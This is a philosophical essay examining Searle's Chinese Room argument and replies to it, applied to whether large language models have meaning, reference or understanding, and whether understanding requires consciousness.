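They imagine someone in the 1860s attacking James Clerk Maxwell's proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should fill with light, but it stays pitch-black. The critic concludes that no arrangement of electromagnetic forces could ever be enough for light.

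The critic is wrong because the man moves the magnet about $10^{15}$ times too slowly to produce visible light. If Maxwell said so, the critic would reply that speed is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything that is essential according to the theory. Maxwell could also say, correctly, that the room is full of waves of the same kind as light, but too long and too weak for human eyes. The critic would laugh at him, much as people laugh at someone who says that the Chinese Room does understand, only very slowly.

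Searle replied that the two cases aren't alike. Physicists explain light by tracing the physical effects of electromagnetic waves, but symbols are abstract and have no physical effects of their own. If the Churchlands meant the physical machine that runs the program, it does have such effects, but strong AI treats the machine's physical features as irrelevant.

Searle seems to have overlooked that believers in strong AI can say that what matters is which of a machine's states cause which others. A program determines this even though it doesn't determine what the machine is made of, and these are causal facts about a physical object. Whether they are enough for meaning is a separate question. Searle regarded the answer as a truth of logic, while the Churchlands thought scientists would have to find out.

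The luminous room undercuts one piece of evidence against the Chinese Room, the impression that nothing happening in it could amount to understanding. People would have had an equally firm impression that waving a magnet couldn't produce light. The comparison doesn't show that the Chinese Room understands anything, and the Churchlands didn't claim that it did.

### Other minds

We infer from other people's behavior that they understand Chinese. The other minds reply is that if a computer behaves as well as they do, we should judge it by the same standard. Searle answered that the question is what he is attributing to other people when he says they have minds, not how he knows that they have them. He said it can't be just computation and its output, because those can exist without understanding.

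The Chinese Room was supposed to establish that last claim, that the right computation can exist without understanding. If the systems reply blocks the inference from the man to the system, Searle has not yet shown this and can't use it here.

Several of the replies to Searle can be combined by imagining a robot that behaves just like a human being, with a computer in its head simulating a whole human brain. Searle rejected this combination, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* paraphrases his response as "zero times three is naught". Still, he agreed that it would be "irresistible" to credit such a robot with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour.

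Sometimes we should stop crediting a machine with understanding when we learn how it works. Block's lookup machine, for example, talks well for an hour but only searches a list. Learning just that a machine runs some kind of program is much less informative, because the program might search a list or might work out its answers. Only someone who already thinks that no program could be enough for understanding will withdraw the credit for that reason alone. People don't stop believing that their friends understand when they learn that their friends' remarks come from cells releasing chemicals.

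Searle has a better reason for treating people differently. He points out that we credit dogs and apes with minds partly because they have eyes, skin and so on, and we assume that similar material has similar effects. Each of us knows of one brain that understands, and other people's brains closely resemble it. That resemblance is real evidence that other people understand, and computers lack it. But it is a much stronger reason to be confident about people than to deny that machines understand. If visitors from another planet learned Chinese and talked sensibly about their journey, hardly anyone would need to examine their brains before deciding that they understood.

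The other minds reply shifts some of the burden of proof to people who accept good conversation as evidence of understanding in one case but not in another. They have to explain the difference, and "it runs a program" is enough only if they have another argument that programs can't understand. The reply doesn't affect the claim about the man, and it refutes nothing, since behaviour can mislead.

### Three thousand years per token

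Hofstadter and Dennett also accused Searle of a conjuring trick. He begins with Schank's very limited program, though a person would need days or months of extremely tedious work to carry out even that by hand at the computer's level of detail. Then, without mentioning the change, he asks the reader to imagine the same man in the room using a rulebook to run a program that passes the Turing test.

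Language models make it possible to put numbers on the difference. Many of them use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose that a model uses 49 billion. Each of those weights requires about one multiplication and one addition, which makes roughly 98 billion operations per token. There are about 31.6 million seconds in a year. A man who did one operation a second and never slept would need

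$$\frac{2\times 49\times 10^{9}}{3.16\times 10^{7}}\approx 3{,}100\ \text{years}$$

to produce a single token. A reply of 100 tokens, about a short paragraph, would take him 310,000 years, and that leaves out the time he would spend processing the question. Printed at 500 numbers to a page, the 49 billion weights would fill 98 million pages. Hofstadter and Dennett had guessed that the man would have to memorise "millions, if not billions" of pages.

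The work would also look very different from the matching of one squiggle with another that Searle described. The man running a language model would see Chinese characters only at the beginning and the end. In between he would multiply decimals for thousands of years, and nothing on the page would suggest that the job involved language.

Searle gave a similar thought experiment for neural networks, in which English speakers in a gymnasium each play the part of one node. The Churchlands answered that a fair simulation of a human brain, with a person for each neuron and a child running messages along each connection, would need at least $10^{14}$ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They also thought his argument didn't apply to networks, because networks don't work by applying rules to symbols. Searle replied that a serial machine can compute anything a parallel machine can,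 so the lone man could do the gymnasium's work by himself. He is right, though a serial machine may take vastly longer, and the point applies to language models too, since they run as ordinary arithmetic.

Dennett thought that speed mattered in principle. In 1987 he argued that it is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, and argued that no amount of slowness rules out thinking. Maudlin seems to have the better case about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

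A believer in strong AI can't easily appeal to speed, because the thesis is that *any* system running the right program understands. If the system must also be fast, then running the program isn't enough, and Searle's conclusion is true, though for a reason he would have disliked. Anyone who keeps the thesis has to accept that the man, his 98 million pages and his 310,000 years of arithmetic would together understand the question.

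That sounds ridiculous, but the man's slowness gives us reason to question our reaction. An AI chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak, so the man is slower than the chip by roughly the same factor as the magnet in the luminous room is too slow to produce visible light. As with Block's lookup machine, people who find the answer obvious are probably picturing something far smaller than the system described, in this case a man with a thick book and an afternoon's work.

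The story prompts two intuitions, and scale affects them differently. The first is that the man doesn't understand Chinese. This holds at any size and, if anything, gets stronger, since 3,100 years of multiplication would teach him no Chinese. The second is that nothing else there understands Chinese either. Searle needs this intuition against the systems reply, but people formed it about a much smaller case. He could answer that size doesn't matter, because meaningless steps don't become meaningful when there are more of them. That may be true, but it is a general claim about symbols and meaning, and imagining a man in a room doesn't show whether it is correct.

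## Whether symbol processing can carry meaning

Searle made that general claim the central premise of a second argument, which doesn't need the story of the room. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, copied the argument out word for word before answering it. In slightly plainer words, it runs:

1. Programs are purely formal, that is, syntactic.
2. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough by itself to produce it.
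3. Minds have mental contents, that is, semantics.
4. So having a program is not enough for having a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, as long as "syntax" means the same thing each time. If having a program were enough for having a mind, it would be enough for having semantics, because minds have semantics. But a program is only syntax, so syntax would be enough for semantics, which Searle denies.

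Searle modeled his view of symbol processing on formal logic. A logician who invents a formal language first lists its symbols and the rules for turning some strings of symbols into others, and later says what the symbols stand for. Anyone can follow the rules and write "Q" after "P" and "if P then Q" without knowing whether P is about rain or debt. In 1989 Searle wrote that formal symbols have no meaning unless someone outside the system gives it to them.

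Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for meaning is clearly true of marks on a logician's page, but less clearly of a running computer, whose states cause one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how the philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by applying it to baking. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough for making a cake.

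### Dennett rejects all three premises

Dennett doubted that programs are purely formal. At the time, lawyers were arguing about whether two programs with different code count as the same program if they do the same thing in the world. If the answer depends partly on details of the machine, he said, a program isn't purely formal. Without any such details, a program isn't even syntax, just marks "as inert as wallpaper".

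This is probably his weakest objection, because supporters of strong AI need to be able to say that two very different machines are running the same program. In 2010 Searle pointed out that we specify what counts as the same program independently of what the machines are made of. Supporters of strong AI who make the hardware part of what defines the program give up part of their thesis.

Dennett agreed that syntax is not enough for semantics if "syntax" means a program lying on a shelf, which can't even add 2 and 2. But he thought that the right program, running on a fast enough machine, is enough for derived intentionality, which he called "the only kind of semantics there is".

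Searle put a computer's states in the same class as the words on a shopping list. The word "eggs" is about eggs only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. On Searle's view, the shopper's thought about eggs has original intentionality, because it is about eggs whether or not anybody interprets it. He also held that a state with original intentionality must at least be capable of becoming conscious.

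Dennett denied that anything has original intentionality, so he rejected the premise that minds have semantic contents in Searle's sense. On Dennett's view, we attribute to the shopper the belief that she is out of eggs because doing so helps us predict that she will buy some. He thought we can treat an animal or a machine in the same way, and that there is no further fact about what its states are really about.

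One problem is that predictions are themselves about something. If Ana's beliefs have content only because Ben finds it useful to interpret her, then Ben's interpretations need content too, and somebody has to interpret Ben. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a case that suggests how to stop this regress. Neurons in brain area V1 respond to edges in what a person sees. Natural selection kept them because they did so, and when one fires with no edge there, its firing is an error. Nobody has to interpret the neurons for this to be true. But then their content comes from causes and history, and most people would call such content original.

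Dennett's claim is therefore more radical than he needs. To answer Searle, he only has to show that a machine can have whatever gives content to a brain. The philosopher Fred Dretske held a view of this kind. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, and that people add by using them. He thought that states acquire genuine content through natural selection or learning, and an adding machine has undergone neither. A language model has undergone learning, though it is an open question whether it is the right kind.

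Searle and Dennett argued about the premises again in The New York Review of Books in 1995. Searle asked which premise Dennett rejected, and Dennett replied that he had rejected all three in a 1987 essay. Searle reread the essay and said it made no serious effort to attack them. He thought Dennett had mistaken a claim about semantics for one about consciousness, and had assumed that anything that behaves as if it has a mind must have one.

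The complaint about effort is partly fair. *Fast Thinking* deals with the three premises in its last few paragraphs and refers the reader to another chapter for the crucial claim that all intentionality is derived. The charge of behaviourism is less fair, because Dennett counted everything observable inside a system as part of its behaviour. He could therefore treat Block's lookup machine differently from a person, even if both gave identical answers.

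### Whether syntax needs an interpreter

In his Chinese Room argument, Searle granted that computers have syntax, but in the 1990s he decided that this conceded too much. He argued that nothing in a machine's physics makes one voltage a 1 and another a 0, and that people assign those values by interpretation. In his view, someone clever enough could interpret the moving molecules in a wall as running WordStar, an early word processor. He concluded that minds can't consist of computation, because computation exists only in relation to an observer, while a person has a mind whether or not anyone interprets her.

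Block, Chalmers and Haugeland all answered that a wall is not a computer. A computer running WordStar shows a "k" when someone presses that key, and it would have shown a "j" if they had pressed "j" instead. A person can match the wall's molecules to one run of the program after the fact, but that doesn't make the wall respond correctly to keys that nobody pressed. Whether a machine would respond correctly doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it.

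Searle's new argument also fits badly with his old one. He had argued that computers lack semantics because programs are formal. But if the formal description is only our way of looking at the machine, we can't use it to show what the machine itself lacks, since the machine itself is a large system of physical causes, as a brain is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that computers may therefore have to get semantics from causes, not from syntax. We could describe a toaster as rewriting 0s as 1s, if light squares of bread count as 0 and dark ones as 1, but "there is no philosophical problem about getting from syntax to breakfast", because the heat browns the bread however we describe it.

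### What counts as syntax in a trained network

The token numbers in a language model are syntax, as arbitrary as the squiggles in Searle's Chinese room. If an engineer renumbered the whole vocabulary and reordered the model's tables to match, the model would answer exactly as before.

The vectors are less arbitrary. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, training places tokens near one another when people use them in similar contexts. A single coordinate still means little. If $Q$ is a rotation, then for any two vectors $x$ and $y$

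$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy)=x\cdot y$$

so an engineer could rotate all the vectors, adjust the weight matrices to compensate, and get the same answers. The rotation changes every coordinate but leaves the distances and angles between the vectors as they were. If the vectors carry any meaning, it is in these relations.

Searle would call all of this syntax, because a person could do the arithmetic without knowing what it was about. But a person could also work through a complete list of which neurons in a brain cause which others to fire, and the list wouldn't include meanings either. The philosopher Georges Rey argues more generally that things we can specify by form alone may still have meanings, which the specification leaves out.

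"Purely formal" can mean either that we can describe a program completely without mentioning meanings, or that a running program has no meanings. Programs are certainly formal in the first sense, but saying that a running program has no meanings assumes what Searle set out to prove.

He can retreat to the more modest claim that fitting a formal description never guarantees that a system has semantics, which many of his critics accept. If the weights of a language model came together by chance on a planet with no people and no apples, its token for "apple" would probably refer to nothing. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that brains are in the same position. If a brain had always been in a vat, with a computer feeding it false experiences, its word "vat" would not refer to vats. What happens inside a brain isn't enough to fix what its words refer to, but nobody concludes from this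 that people's words refer to nothing. We have to ask what else is needed, and whether actual language models have it.

### Three animals on a graph

Wright's case against Searle in Nonzero begins with a graph on which he plots animals by how deadly and how fast they are. He puts the rattlesnake at (8, 3), the tiger at (10, 10) and the scorpion at (5, 2). Pythagoras gives the distances:

$$d(\text{rattlesnake},\text{scorpion})=\sqrt{(8-5)^2+(3-2)^2}\approx 3.2$$

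The rattlesnake is 7.3 from the tiger, and the tiger is 9.4 from the scorpion. The two venomous animals, the rattlesnake and the scorpion, are closest together, although neither axis measures venom.

In training, a language model acquires a similar map with thousands of dimensions. Wright compares a word's position on this map with the characteristics a person would list if asked what a tiger is. He concludes that language models have semantics, and that Searle's room lacked it because the man's manuals only gave rules for turning one string of symbols into another.

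But Wright chose his axes and numbers because he already knew about the animals. Suppose instead that a program reads a hundred sentences about each animal, counts how many contain the word "deadly" and how many contain "fast", and happens to get the same numbers. The distances will be the same, but now the graph is a record of how people write. Such a record can be misleading about meaning. People use "hot" and "cold" in very similar sentences, so simple word counts tend to put opposites close together.

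If someone replaced each word in the sentences with its own nonsense word, the program would produce the same graph. A reader could see that a blick is closer to a wug than to a dax, but not that all three are animals. Three villages 3.2, 7.3 and 9.4 kilometres apart would fit the distances just as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that such structural matches are trivially easy to find, so representing a set of things must take more than matching its structure.

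A second match is much harder to find for a large vocabulary, because 50,000 words have more than a billion distances between them to get right. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, mention work in which researchers aligned the word maps of different languages and translated between them without knowing in advance which words corresponded. That could hardly work unless people who speak different languages used words in broadly similar patterns, presumably because they live in the same world.

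Closeness on the map therefore records usage, but usage contains a great deal of information about the things people talk about. Containing information is not enough for meaning, since smoke contains information about fire and nobody thinks that smoke means anything by it.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the missing connection the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knew no language and tried to learn Chinese using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese would find every word defined by more Chinese words, and would never learn what any of them meant.

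The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller posed a similar problem for language models in 2020. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they think trying to reconstruct those intentions from the form of the messages alone is hopeless.

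They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away, for instance when asked how to build a coconut catapult. But by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus that the castaways may never detect.

The octopus still couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects. Knowing which words go with "coconut" wouldn't help, because it couldn't pick out what those words refer to either. But lacking this one ability doesn't by itself show that the octopus means nothing by the word. To reach that conclusion, Bender and Koller need a theory of meaning that makes the ability essential.

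### Meaning from relations

Piantadosi and Hill think Bender and Koller assume such a theory without defending it. Many meaningful expressions refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" or "aphid-sized accordion". Other words refer to things, but we don't seem to understand them by knowing what those things are like. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use stamps made of pheromones. People can see that these would all be stamps without having considered them before. They rely on how "stamp" is related to "letter", "payment" and "delivery".

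On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, much like colour, which matters for some concepts and not others. The octopus is missing part of the role of "coconut", just as people who didn't know that water is H₂O were missing part of the role of "water" but still meant something by the word.

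They also explain how a model might learn these roles from text. Physicists can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Similarly, human concepts produced the text that models train on, so the text should contain clues to how those concepts are related. Whether a particular model has found these clues depends on its internal states, and we can't settle that by looking at its design or training data.

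Conceptual role theory is most convincing about words like "and", which refers to nothing in the world and gets its meaning from how it combines with true and false sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that most words need more than structure to have meaning, but they allow that structure may be enough for words like "and". If so, syntax is sometimes enough for semantics, and Searle's central premise needs an exception. Searle could reply that "and" still means nothing *to* the machine, but that concerns whether the machine grasps the meaning, not whether its symbol has one.

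The theory explains "coconut" less well. Perpetual motion machines don't exist, but machines do, and people have seen them move. If every word got its meaning only from other words, we would have the same problem as with the blicks and wugs. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something outside the network must explain why ours fits our world. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that a model's network fits because it came from people who live in that world. That seems to me to explain the fit, but it relies on a causal connection between the model and the world as well as on relations among words.

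### Borrowed reference

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) emphasize how other people connect a speaker to what a word refers to. They start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) retells one of their examples. Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from people who use it for the mathematician. She has had no contact with him, and her only belief about him is false, but she still refers to him when she uses the name because she got it from people who did. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model could get its words in the same way. Its inputs are only text, but that text has a history that leads back to the things it is about.

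*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* accepts externalism but argues that a speaker's intentions help fix reference. A parrot that picked up "Peano" from a mathematician's household would have the right history too, but few people would say it was referring to anyone. Lucy differs from the parrot because she intends to use the name as other people do.

Whether a language model has anything like that intention depends on what an intention is. Piantadosi and Hill distinguish between using an internal representation of what words mean to produce them and planning what to achieve by saying them. They think language models do the first and probably do some of the second, in an implicit way. Neither would count if an intention has to be conscious, but if it only has to guide the use of the word, researchers can look for it inside the model.

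*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces a longer chain, from things to human practices, then to language, training data, a model's weights and finally its outputs. It treats any resulting reference as derivative, because the source is still what people do in the world. Whether this concedes Searle's point depends on what "derivative" means. A schoolgirl who has only read about uranium owes the word's reference to other people, but once she has learned the word, her thoughts are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them. By contrast, Searle holds that the shopping list always depends on interpreters for its meaning.

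Suppose that everyone vanishes while a language model goes on running a dam. It reads the instruments, writes "heavy rain" in a log when they detect it, and opens the gates whenever that entry appears. The log is still about rain if the model's words are like the schoolgirl's, but no longer means anything if they are like the shopping list. The schoolgirl seems the better comparison, because if the model opens the gates on a dry day after a faulty entry, the natural explanation is that the log was wrong about the rain. Searle would say this is only our way of describing the dam.

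### Being wrong about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think models can inherit reference through testimony, as most people do with the term "enriched uranium". But they don't think a causal chain is enough, because a representation must be able to be wrong. Neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, can misrepresent edges because their function is to detect them. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent the fire that caused it.

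Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what function training gives a language model. Predicting the next token concerns only text, so a bad prediction is a mistake about text. But during fine-tuning, people rank the model's outputs partly by their truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on these rankings gives the model the further function of producing true statements. A model with that function misrepresents the world if it outputs "Canberra is in New Zealand."

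The obvious objection is that people reward answers they believe, including some false ones, so the model's function may only be to please them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a representation needn't be accurate to have a function, since prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. That explains how a model could be unreliable about the truth, but not why truth is its target. Training on problems that a computer can check makes a better case that it is. If a model's code fails when the computer runs it, the model has made a mistake, whatever anybody thinks of the code.

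Even if this argument works, it doesn't show that language models understand anything, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it does. Neurons in V1 represent edges without understanding them, and a language model could likewise have states that are really about coconuts and still understand nothing. Such states would refute the claim that computers have only syntax, but they wouldn't establish strong AI.

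### Cameras, robots and eyes

According to the robot reply, it's true that a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means, but one with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms could learn words as a child does, by seeing and handling things.

Searle answered by adding a ticker tape to the room. The tape prints digits from a video camera. The man doesn't know where the digits come from, but his rulebook tells him what to do with them. They give him more work without helping him understand Chinese. Searle concluded that a camera supplies only more symbols.

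Wright thinks image-reading models supply the link to the world that Searle demanded. Someone can point a phone at an apple and ask what it is, and the model will name it and suggest desserts. He says such a model "would know an apple if it met one on the street". A model that recognises coconuts in photographs can indeed pick one out, which the octopus couldn't do. But this doesn't answer Searle, because the photograph reaches the model as numbers, just as the camera's picture reaches the man in Searle's room.

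In 1980, Fodor pointed out a weakness in Searle's answer. A man with a rulebook may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a word, but that doesn't mean every link is wrong. The man also doesn't know where the digits come from, but we can infer no more about the whole robot from that than we could about the whole room from his not knowing Chinese.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have a different reason to doubt that cameras are enough. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But like a language model, it would still be learning from records of how others interact with the world.

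Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about real systems. In a project called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures don't change the language model, so the robot's body does nothing to ground the model's words. By contrast, Hill and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a virtual world. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object, received the text "This is a dax", and then earned a reward for picking up the dax when told to. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's word "dax" refers to the object.

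They are less convincing about CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They say that nothing in its training gave it a function that concerns the world. But a caption that says "dog" under a picture of a cat is wrong about what the picture shows, and the training penalised such mismatches. If people's rankings can give a language model the function of telling the truth, it is hard to see why people's captions can't do something similar for CLIP.

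Systems that act get more direct correction. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects, and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts. If such a system is wrong about where the apple is, failing to pick it up can reveal the error.

Searle would still say that the feedback arrives as symbols. But when a person looks at an apple, light strikes the retina and the brain receives only electrical impulses from the optic nerve. Impulses from the ear are much the same, and a single impulse doesn't show whether it came from an apple or a trumpet. If a coded signal can't connect a computer with the world, it is unclear how one connects a person with it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would show that human brains can't understand anything, because they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that are meaningless in themselves.

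A defender of Searle can reply that nerve impulses are physical causes, not symbols, and that the brain responds to them without anybody assigning them a meaning. But the voltages in a computer are physical causes too, and Searle himself later insisted that they are symbols only because we interpret them that way.

A better reply is that the brain gets its semantics from its own causal powers rather than from sensory signals. According to Searle, these powers produce intentionality, and signals from the eyes mean something to a person because her brain already has them. This reply is consistent and explains why adding a camera to a computer wouldn't help, but it makes the argument depend on powers that Searle didn't identify. He allowed that silicon chips might have them and called this an empirical question, but he also held that a robot's behaviour could never show that it had them. Dennett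 asked how anyone could then know that the brains of left-handed people have them.

Harnad defended Searle in another way. He thought symbols need a robot's connections to the world, but by 2012 he was arguing that even a robot with fully grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding them.

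## Whether understanding requires consciousness

In his original 1980 argument, Searle wrote about understanding and intentionality, and hardly mentioned the feeling that Harnad's robot lacks. A footnote shows that he didn't equate intentionality with consciousness. Beliefs and desires have intentionality because they are about something, while undirected anxiety doesn't, even though people feel it. Searle mentions consciousness once in the argument, when he allows that a different chemistry might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it", although Wright claims in Nonzero that the paper never mentions it.

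By 2010 Searle was describing his result differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying he had shown years earlier that running a program is not by itself sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

The Chinese room can't show that running a program isn't enough for consciousness. To show that, Searle needs a case in which the program runs without consciousness, and the man in the room is conscious the whole time. He does lack any conscious understanding of Chinese, but someone who thinks a program could produce understanding without consciousness can accept that. For a case with no consciousness at all, Searle would have to return to the water pipes, where there is no one to report what is missing.

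A system without intentionality may still be conscious, since by Searle's own account people can feel anxiety that isn't about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a program might create understanding without consciousness, and that an elaborate robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

### Dennett's charge and Searle's answer

Dennett complained in 1987 that Searle was really talking about consciousness. He thought Searle had confused the claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce consciousness of meaning. He pointed out that Searle dismissed a robot that gets along well in the world because it "might be a total zombie", which is a worry about experience, not about what the robot's symbols mean. He also thought the Chinese room story was persuasive because it takes the point of view of the man in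 the room, who notices that he doesn't understand. According to Dennett, Searle never considered that meaning might be unconscious.

Searle answered in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously, because syntax isn't enough for either kind of understanding.

Searle is right about the man, who can't even pick out the symbol for "hamburger". But the systems reply applies here too, so Searle again has to rely on his premise about syntax, which Dennett disputes.

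The reply also understates how much Searle's view depended on consciousness. Five years earlier he had argued that no state can be about anything unless it could, at least in principle, become conscious. Dennett called the connection a confusion, but by 1995 Searle had given an argument for it.

### The connection principle

Searle named this thesis the connection principle in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990). The principle allows a belief to be unconscious at times. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, which fits the principle because she could wake up and think so.

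His argument depends on what he called aspectual shape, the fact that we always represent a thing in some particular way and not in others. Suppose Ana is angry with the driver who keeps taking her parking space, and doesn't know that he is her dentist. She is angry with him as the driver, not as her dentist, and if she were angry with him as her dentist, it would be a different anger.

Searle thinks that while Ana sleeps, her anger exists only as a state of her neurons. He also thinks that even a complete description of her neurons or behaviour cannot settle under which aspect she represents the man. Yet her anger still represents him under a particular aspect, as the driver. Searle concludes that the neurons count as anger at the driver only because they can cause a conscious thought about him as the driver. Smith (1999), in *John Searle*, says that for Searle unconscious states are only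 derivatively mental.

The principle rules out much of cognitive science. Psychologists often explain vision or grammar by rules that people follow but cannot become aware of. Searle held that the mind contains no such rules. In his view, neurons produce a regular pattern, and an observer who describes the pattern as rule-following is really speculating about neurophysiology.

In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubted that many cognitive scientists care whether such deeply unconscious states count as "mental". They could probably give up the word quite easily, but it would be harder to give up the idea that these states have content, because a theory that the visual system works out depth from shading needs states that represent shading.

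Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, are less respectful of Searle's argument. They say it amounts to his failure to think of anything except potential consciousness that would separate original intentionality from the fake kind. That is a little unfair to his point about aspects, but they have found the weak step. Ana's brain presumably keeps two collections of information about this man, one containing a red van and the time 8.15, and the other containing cold hands and an unpaid bill. Her anger is connected to the first. If she found out that both were about the same man, the two collections would merge and she might change dentists. A scientist who could trace these connections would seem to know under which aspect she was angry, even while she slept. Searle would say that the scientist had found only something that behaves as if it had an aspect, but he would need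 a reason other than that the description leaves out experience.

Some accounts of intentionality also never mention consciousness. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) answers Searle with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, which ties intentionality to a state's proper function. Edge-detecting neurons in V1 are a good test of the two views because nobody is ever aware of a single one firing. Anyone who agrees that such a neuron can misrepresent an edge should reject the connection principle, at least for simple representation, though understanding a sentence might require more.

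### Meaning and how it feels

The philosopher Terry Horgan argued in 2013 that the real moral of the Chinese Room is that genuine original intentionality requires internal states that are felt, and whose felt character is itself directed at things. This is stricter than Searle's principle, which requires only that a state could become conscious.

Ambiguous sentences give some support to the claim that understanding requires consciousness. "The chicken is ready to eat" can be about a hungry bird or a cooked one. When readers switch from one meaning to the other, the words stay the same, but most notice a change in their experience. That experience may be what gives the sentence its meaning for them. But what they are ready to do also changes, from fetching corn for the bird to fetching a plate. Perhaps this readiness is the understanding, and the experience merely comes with it.

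An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is meant to separate understanding from conscious experience. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, but you have the experience of hearing and understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" You still answer 12, because the rest of your processing is what it should be for 5 and 7.

If the felt character of your experience determines what you understood, then you understood a question about 10 and 14 and got it wrong, since the answer is 24. Your answer to the question you were asked was right only by chance. That becomes very hard to believe if the same thing happens for years, with every sum, shopping list and train time. It is more natural to say that you understand perfectly well and have peculiar experiences.

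Horgan's supporters can object that nobody could have this experience without being surprised to hear herself say "12". If she were surprised, she would probably mention it, and her processing would no longer match an ordinary person's. If she weren't surprised, it is hard to see in what sense she had the experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14. So the example works only if experience can vary while everything a person does or is inclined to do stays fixed, which some people deny.

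Evidence about unconscious processing avoids this difficulty because it comes from real people. In masked priming experiments, researchers flash a word such as "doctor" too briefly for people to report seeing it. People may then recognise "nurse" faster than an unrelated word. Psychologists have argued about how well the early experiments ruled out brief glimpses of the first word, but if the effect is real, people unconsciously process something about a word's meaning. This counts against Horgan more than against Searle, who can point out that the same people would consciously understand "doctor" if it stayed on the screen longer.

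Searle himself gave a reason not to treat understanding as a feeling. In his 1995 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he argued that people can't be wrong about being conscious, because if it consciously seems to me that I am conscious, then I am. But people can be wrong about whether they understand something, like the student who recited the definition of inflation. Understanding might still require consciousness, as winning a race requires running, but it must involve more than feeling that one understands.

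### The zombie problem

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that looks and behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A zombie would discuss novels and correct people's grammar, but if understanding requires experience, it would do so without understanding anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if understanding requires consciousness, we can't tell who really understands English, because we can't tell zombies from people who have experiences. Natural selection wouldn't favour conscious animals over zombies either, since it favours animals that use information well, and by hypothesis a zombie uses it just as well. It then becomes puzzling how genuine understanding could have evolved, and it begins to look as if there is no real difference between genuine understanding and what a zombie has.

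The first half of this seems weaker than it looks, because our inability to detect something doesn't prove that it isn't there. If a man hides a headache so well that nobody ever finds out, the headache is still a real difference between him and someone without one.

The evolutionary half also has an answer. Bats fly without feathers, but that doesn't make it mysterious that birds evolved them. Similarly, conscious understanding may be how our ancestors' brains managed to use information well, even if a different mechanism could have done the same job without it. This answer requires consciousness to have effects in the brain. Searle can accept that, since he regards consciousness as a biological feature of the brain with causes and effects, but people who think experience has no effects can't use this answer.

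Zombies don't refute the link between understanding and consciousness, but if we accept that link, conversation is no longer enough to show that anybody understands. This matters little among human beings, because we can also rely on the similarity of our brains. Dennett thought that even this reassurance was mysterious on Searle's account, because Searle never explained how the brain's biochemistry ensures that none of us is a zombie.

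### If the link holds, what about language models?

A language model doesn't have a brain like ours, so if understanding requires experience, its performance in conversation can't settle whether it understands. It could answer every question correctly without experiencing anything, or have experiences and still fail at long division, as many people do.

Asking the model isn't much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that in 2024 ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it understood English words. A little later, when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it said that it did and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text contains both opinions, and developers can train a model to express either.

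Wright thinks people who say computers don't understand because they aren't conscious have made their view "impervious to counterargument". That is a fair complaint about anyone who presents the view as a finding, but the view could be true even if we never managed to test it.

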